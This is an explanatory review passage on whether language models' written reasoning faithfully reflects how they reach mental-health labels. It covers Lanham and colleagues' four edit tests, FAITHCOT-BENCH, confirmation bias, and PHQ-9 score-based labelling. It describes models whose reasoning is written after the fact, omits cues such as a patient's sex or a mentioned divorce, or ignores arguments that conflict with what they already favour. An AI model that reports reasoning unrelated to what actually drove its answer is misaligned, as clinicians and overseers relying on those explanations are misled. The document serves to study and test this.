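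GPT-4o-mini then compared the explanations with and without each opening and flagged 3,128 for unsupported assumptions about the patient's group, of which 193 concerned mental health. No clinician checked the flags. The flags show where demographic reasoning appeared in an explanation. They don't measure how often it was missing when a demographic detail had changed the answer, as a planted-cue test would. Purkayastha and colleagues add that a changed answer is not always unfair, since sex or race can be clinically relevant.

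Changing "dad" to "mum" in the father's post would avoid the garbled text, but the explanations would need careful scoring. A word search would count "A mother of two who wakes at four" as an acknowledgement, even though the phrase mentions the writer's sex without presenting it as a reason.

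## Whether the label depends on the written reasoning

Researchers can also edit the reasoning that the model wrote before its label, without removing symptoms from the post or planting cues in it. If the label changes, the reasoning had some influence, but if it stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the model didn't need the reasoning. The main experiments of this kind used exam questions and general-knowledge tasks, not mental-health text.

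### Four edits to the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the four tests that most later work uses. Suppose a model places the invented father at "ideation" on Krishnan and colleagues' suicide-risk scale after writing this:

> He wakes at four and has lost interest in football. He thinks his children would be better off without him. He says he wouldn't do anything and mentions no plan. These are passive thoughts, so the level is ideation.

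| Test | What the researchers do to the reasoning | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Give the model none of it, then one sentence, then two, and ask for the label each time | How early the label settles |
| Mistake | Change the third sentence to "He has made a plan" and let the model continue from there | Whether the label moves to "behavior" |
| Paraphrase | Reword the opening and let the model continue | Whether accuracy falls, which would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information |
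| Filler | Replace all of it with dots | Whether accuracy rises above the level with no reasoning, which would suggest that extra computation helps |

Two of the tests, truncating the reasoning and inserting mistakes into it, check for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after it has already reached its conclusion. The other two check for ways the reasoning could improve the label other than through its visible content.

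Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a chat model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences each. To score truncation, they gave the model increasing amounts of its reasoning and plotted how often its answer matched the answer it gave with all of its reasoning. The score is the area above that curve, and a score of 0 means the answer never changed.

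Suppose that 100 pieces of reasoning have three sentences each. The label matches the final one in 70 cases with no reasoning, 80 after one sentence, 90 after two and 100 after all three. The mismatches are 30, 20, 10 and 0, so if straight lines join the points, the area above the curve is

(25 + 15 + 5) / 3 = 15%

or 0.15, where 25, 15 and 5 are the midpoints of the three intervals.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Change with reasoning, in points | Truncation score | Mistake score |
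|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | +15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | +1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (mixed exams) | 68% | +3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | +4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | +2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | +2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
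| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | +0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The written reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra questions but less than 10% of the questions in each of the three science sets. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost the same, and replacing it with dots brought no gain, so neither information hidden in the wording nor extra computation seems to explain the improvements.

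Within the same model family, larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter version changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion version did. On addition problems, dependence also fell as the sums became easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a capable model may already be confident of the answer, and that people who need faithful reasoning might choose a smaller model. In suicide-risk screening, a smaller model could miss more cases, even if its labels depended more on its reasoning. The models tested are several years old, so the sizes at which dependence falls may have changed.

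Lanham and colleagues tested whether dots made answers more accurate, whereas Zaman and Srivastava counted reasoning as faithful if replacing it with a single "..." changed the answer. A changed answer is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because the dots themselves may have changed it, much as "REDACTED" might in a post. Long strings of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two of Lanham and colleagues' tasks, possibly, they suspected, because such text was rare in the model's training data.

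The effect of an inserted mistake could be harder to interpret for posts than for algebra. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, the researchers change a question's figure of 24% to 20% in the reasoning. The model then calculates 6% instead of 7.2% and picks 4.67%, since 6% isn't one of the options. If the inserted mistake is "He has made a plan", a model can check the father's post, find no plan and keep the label "ideation". The test would count that as ignoring the reasoning, though a clinician would want the model to keep the correct label.

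### Why an accuracy gap doesn't measure dependence

Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning is no substitute for editing the reasoning, because it can miss labels that the reasoning changed. If reasoning corrects 10 labels in 100 and makes another 10 wrong, accuracy stays the same even though 20 labels depended on the reasoning. On a scale with several levels, reasoning can also replace one wrong label with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

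Many answers can change even when accuracy changes little. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, MedGemma's accuracy fell by only 5.7 points, but at least 30% of its answers changed. In Lanham and colleagues' results, LogiQA had almost no gain in accuracy but the second-highest dependence on the reasoning. Accuracy fell on HellaSwag, but its answers depended on the reasoning more than those on four tasks where accuracy rose.

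*Reliable Clinical Reasoning in Mental-Health LLMs* (Gichuru, 2026), an unreviewed student assignment, uses the accuracy gap to measure faithfulness in mental-health models. It describes a gap near zero as a sign of "decorative" reasoning, but ranks the model with the smallest gap best.

The difference in accuracy between two prompts sets a minimum on how many labels changed. With Krishnan and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled about 73 fewer of 516 Reddit posts correctly, so at least that many labels changed. In Chen's study of depression severity, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash missed 26 more of the 56 severe posts in DepSeverity when it reasoned first, so at least 26 of those labels changed. These results are the strongest evidence that reasoning harms mental-health classification, and they are also evidence that it affects the labels. They are less direct evidence than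 an editing test, because the prompts differed in more than the request for reasoning.

Researchers who have run both prompts can count exactly how many labels changed by comparing them post by post. They would also need to run the direct prompt twice to measure how many labels change by chance.

### Comparing the tests with human judgement

Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of how the model reached its answers, so they could not verify their tests. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used human judgement instead. Two experts in language-model reasoning read more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four models on logic, general facts, maths and biology, and labelled each faithful or unfaithful. They looked for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps, contradictions and one-sided selection of evidence.

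The researchers then tested how well 11 methods could find the explanations that the experts had called unfaithful. The table gives F1 scores for five of the methods, averaged here over the four models.

| Method | Logic | General facts | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 31 | 35 | 25 | 37 |
| Truncation | 42 | 42 | 31 | 49 |
| Inserted mistake | 40 | 46 | 52 | 41 |
| Paraphrase | 40 | 45 | 31 | 43 |
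| Another language model as judge | 67 | 62 | 59 | 60 |

The editing tests did only somewhat better than guessing. Shen and colleagues argue that an edit is informative only if it changes a step the answer depends on, which is more likely in maths, where each line builds on the one before. The scores for inserted mistakes fit this explanation: they were far above guessing in maths and barely above it in biology. The truncation scores don't, because their advantage over guessing was smallest in maths.

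These scores may depend as much on the human labels as on the tests. The experts judged what they could see in the text, and as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, reading an explanation can't show what caused the answer. A language model that looks for similar signs in the same text would naturally agree with the experts most. Shen and colleagues describe the signs as substitutes for a decision process that nobody can observe, and say future work should examine whether the signs match that process.

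Reading the reasoning and testing the effect of edits to it can also produce opposite rankings of models. The experts found more unfaithful reasoning from the small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, than from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, larger models usually depended less on what they wrote. Both could be true if stronger models write more orderly reasoning and need it less. A clinician who judged suicide-risk classifiers by the quality of their written reasoning could then favor the one whose labels depend least on it.

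The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers (23%) and faithful for 189 of 393 wrong ones (48%), so whether an answer was correct did not reliably show whether they would judge its reasoning faithful.

### When the model already favours a label

Even when editing the reasoning changes the label, something else may have decided what the model wrote. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, examined this by splitting the process into two stages:

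P(R, A | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

Here Q is the question, R the reasoning and A the answer. If the model already favours an answer, that leaning could shape the reasoning in the first stage and, in the second, lead the model to disregard reasoning that supports a different answer.

To measure the leaning, Wan and colleagues recorded the probability of each option when the model answered directly. They then calculated entropy, scaled to run from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for none. With two labels, this is

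H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the probability of one of them. In the earlier example, the father's shortened post had a 0.96 probability of "depressed", which gives an entropy of 0.24. With only one symptom left, the probability was 0.60 and the entropy would be 0.97. The model leans strongly in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

The detailed results come from the open model Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. When Mistral leaned strongly towards an answer, its reasoning was shorter, focused more on explaining that answer, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others and was more likely to support its original answer. For the father's post, a model that leaned strongly towards one label might list the early waking and the lost interest without addressing whether the tiredness has a physical cause.

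Easy questions partly explain this pattern, because a model will be confident about them and they need little explanation. Wan and colleagues' second experiment is more informative because they gave one model reasoning that another had written. They used only cases where the reasoning contained enough information to settle the question and supported a different answer from the one the receiving model favoured. The table shows how often the receiving model followed the reasoning.

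| Questions | Writer and reader | Strong leaning | Medium leaning | Weak leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B writes, OLMo2-7B reads | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B writes, Mistral-7B reads | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B writes, OLMo2-7B reads | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B writes, Mistral-7B reads | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

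When the models leaned strongly toward one answer, they followed borrowed reasoning for a different answer only 38% to 51% of the time. They followed it less often on SocialIQA, which asks about social situations and is probably closer to a mental-health post. A model can therefore be given an adequate argument for one label and still choose another. This isn't always a fault, since the borrowed reasoning could be wrong.

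Together, these results show that no editing test can establish that the written reasoning discloses everything that mattered. Such tests check whether changing the reasoning's content can change the label. This dependence is necessary for the reasoning to have driven the label, but it can exist even when the reasoning omits an important influence. Suppose the word "divorce" makes a model favour "depressed", and the model then supports that label by writing about early waking and football. Deleting those sentences might well change the label, and the truncation test would correctly detect dependence, but the reasoning would never mention the divorce. Zaman and Srivastava's experiment with hints found this kind of indirect influence.

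A failed test doesn't prove that the written reasoning is unfaithful. A model might reach "depressed" by working through the father's symptoms, even if it could have reached the same label without writing anything. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, since it may correctly describe what the model did. Their tests show only whether the answer needed the written steps.

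### Reasons before and after the label

Reasons written after the label can't have caused it. In Teng and colleagues' prompt, the binary label comes first, then the causes, and finally the model's predicted PHQ-8 score, so the causes could influence the score but not the label.

An explanation written after the label may still be accurate. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, helped observers predict the models' other answers. Reasons written before the label can affect it, but they might not.

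Researchers can measure the effect of order by keeping the question the same and changing whether the model answers or explains first. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) gives two prompts for doing this with questions about images. In one, the model answers first, and a second message then tells it to explain that answer and mention only the objects relevant to its decision. In the other, it explains before answering. The same design would work for posts, with symptoms in place of objects.

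*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (2025) found that explanations written before the answer were no more faithful than those written after it on general language tasks, such as choosing which of two sentences defies common sense. The paper suggests that the models may not have needed to reason before answering. This fits the sceptics' argument that labelling a post involves few intermediate results to write down. If so, asking a depression classifier for its reasons before the label may make little difference to how faithful those reasons are.

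In a third arrangement, the model reasons first and then bases both its answer and a separate explanation on that reasoning. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) reports that models often copied partial decisions from the reasoning into both the answer and the explanation, which therefore agreed closely. If the reasoning about the father's post included "sleep: disturbed", the label and the explanation could both draw on that entry. The explanation would then be connected to the label, but the reason the model wrote "disturbed" would still be unknown.

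Copying can also make the label seem to depend on the reasoning more than it does. When the reasoning ends "so the level is ideation", the model may repeat that last word as its label. Changing the word would probably change the label, even if the sentences about the children and the missing plan had no effect. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the opening parts of the reasoning because the final steps almost always state the answer.

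### Labels computed from symptom scores

A designer can guarantee that the label depends on the stated reasons by having a program compute the label from them. Lanham and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model writes a short program and ordinary software runs it to get the answer. For depression screening, the program could use the PHQ-9 calculation. The model scores each symptom from 0 to 3, and the program adds the scores and returns "depressed" if the total is 10 or more.

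Here is how a model might score the father's original post.

| PHQ-9 item | Evidence in the post | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | "now I don't even want to go" | 2 |
| Low mood | None stated | 0 |
| Sleep | "I wake at four every morning" | 3 |
| Tiredness | "I'm just so tired" | 2 |
| Appetite | None | 0 |
| Feeling bad about himself | "the kids would be better off without me" | 1 |
| Concentration | None | 0 |
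| Slowed or restless movement | None | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | "Some nights", with the same thought about the children | 1 |

The total is 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 9, so the program returns "not depressed". A clinician can see that one more point on any item would change the label. She can also see that the program counted silence about mood as a zero, which she may well want to overrule. If the model had scored the tiredness 3, the total would be 10, and removing the sleep score would then lower it to 7. She can work this out without editing the post or running the model again.

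Using a program to calculate the result doesn't have to make it less accurate. Kebe and colleagues' models did better when a program added up their ten MADRS scores than when they gave a total themselves, though the two methods also differed in other ways.

The guarantee covers only the step from the scores to the label, not why tiredness received 2 instead of 3. If the model gave a mother 3 for the same words, her total would be 10 and her label "depressed", and neither table of scores would mention sex. Cues that might influence a label without appearing in the reasoning can influence a symptom score in the same way. Researchers would need to run removal and planted-cue tests on each score, although why the model chose a score is a narrower question than why it chose the label.

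A model may also form an overall impression first and fit the item scores to it. Scoring each item in a separate request prevents the model from adjusting one score to match another, but every request still includes text that could create the same impression.

The scores must also be right. In *Exploring The Potential of Large Language Models for Assisting with Mental Health Diagnostic Assessments*, Roy, Surana and colleagues (2025) had models mark which PHQ-9 symptoms appeared in social-media posts. GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral reached F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.93. The reference set contained only GPT-4o annotations that clinicians had agreed with, so it probably left out many hard cases. GPT-4o-mini's reported precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.98 are also inconsistent with its F1 of 0.92, because they would give 0.97. Even perfect yes-or-no answers would not produce a PHQ-9 total, which depends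 on how often each symptom occurs, and many posts don't include that.

### Symptom detection in adolescents' notes

In *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors*, Ignashina, Bondaronek and colleagues (2026) tested a complete system of this type on hospital notes about patients aged 15 to 17. They had language models look for 16 symptoms, including low motivation, irritability and not going to school. They argue that having language models find evidence is safer than having them make the classification.

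Three models read 85 notes from 22 patients, which annotators had labelled by hand.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 (small version) | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Llama often treated one symptom as evidence of others. It might infer overeating from a mention of sadness, and in one case it inferred irritability from anxiety. When a note contained only a high PHQ-9 total, the models tended to assume that every symptom was present. These are examples of the overall-impression problem. A program that added up Llama's findings would show a clinician a long list of symptoms, some of them inferred from a single piece of evidence or from the PHQ-9 total that the list was supposed to explain.

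The comparison between models is uncertain because they received different prompts and different amounts of each note. Some symptoms were also very rare. For example, FLAN-T5's F1 of 0.80 for self-loathing is based on two notes.

To produce the final label, Ignashina and colleagues ran FLAN-T5 on the notes of 924 patients, half with a depression diagnosis and half matched controls. They calculated the share of each patient's notes that showed each symptom, so a patient with sleep problems in three of four notes scored 0.75 for sleep. A conventional classifier trained on these 16 numbers then separated the two groups. It learned how to combine the symptoms from the data instead of using the PHQ-9's sum or its cut-off of 10.

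The best classifier had an area under the curve of 0.71, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen patient with depression above a randomly chosen control about 71% of the time. Its precision was 0.78, but its recall was only 0.52, so it missed nearly half of the patients with depression. A language model trained directly on the most recent note had an area under the curve of 0.60. The symptom-based system could draw on several notes, so the difference may not be due to the symptom scores alone. The researchers say that longer histories did not help the direct model in preliminary experiments.

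Because the symptom findings are separate from the classification, reviewers can trace some errors to their source. FLAN-T5 recorded overeating when a note described a patient's "good appetite" during recovery from an illness. A clinician who saw that entry beside the sentence could delete the entry and recalculate the result. She would find the effect harder to predict than with the PHQ-9, where every point counts equally. Logistic regression, which multiplies each symptom's value by a fixed weight, would make the effect easier to follow and was only slightly less accurate, at 0.68.

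### Inspecting the model's internals

Neither editing tests nor computed labels show why the model wrote a particular sentence or gave a particular score. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could test whether it already represents "depressed" before it writes any reasoning, and whether changing the representation of a cue such as "divorce" changes the symptom scores. *Risk and Refusal* applies internal methods to posts about suicidal thoughts, but it studies why models refuse to reply, not how they assign labels. Companies rarely give outsiders this access to their commercial models, and a representation that predicts the label may not have caused it.
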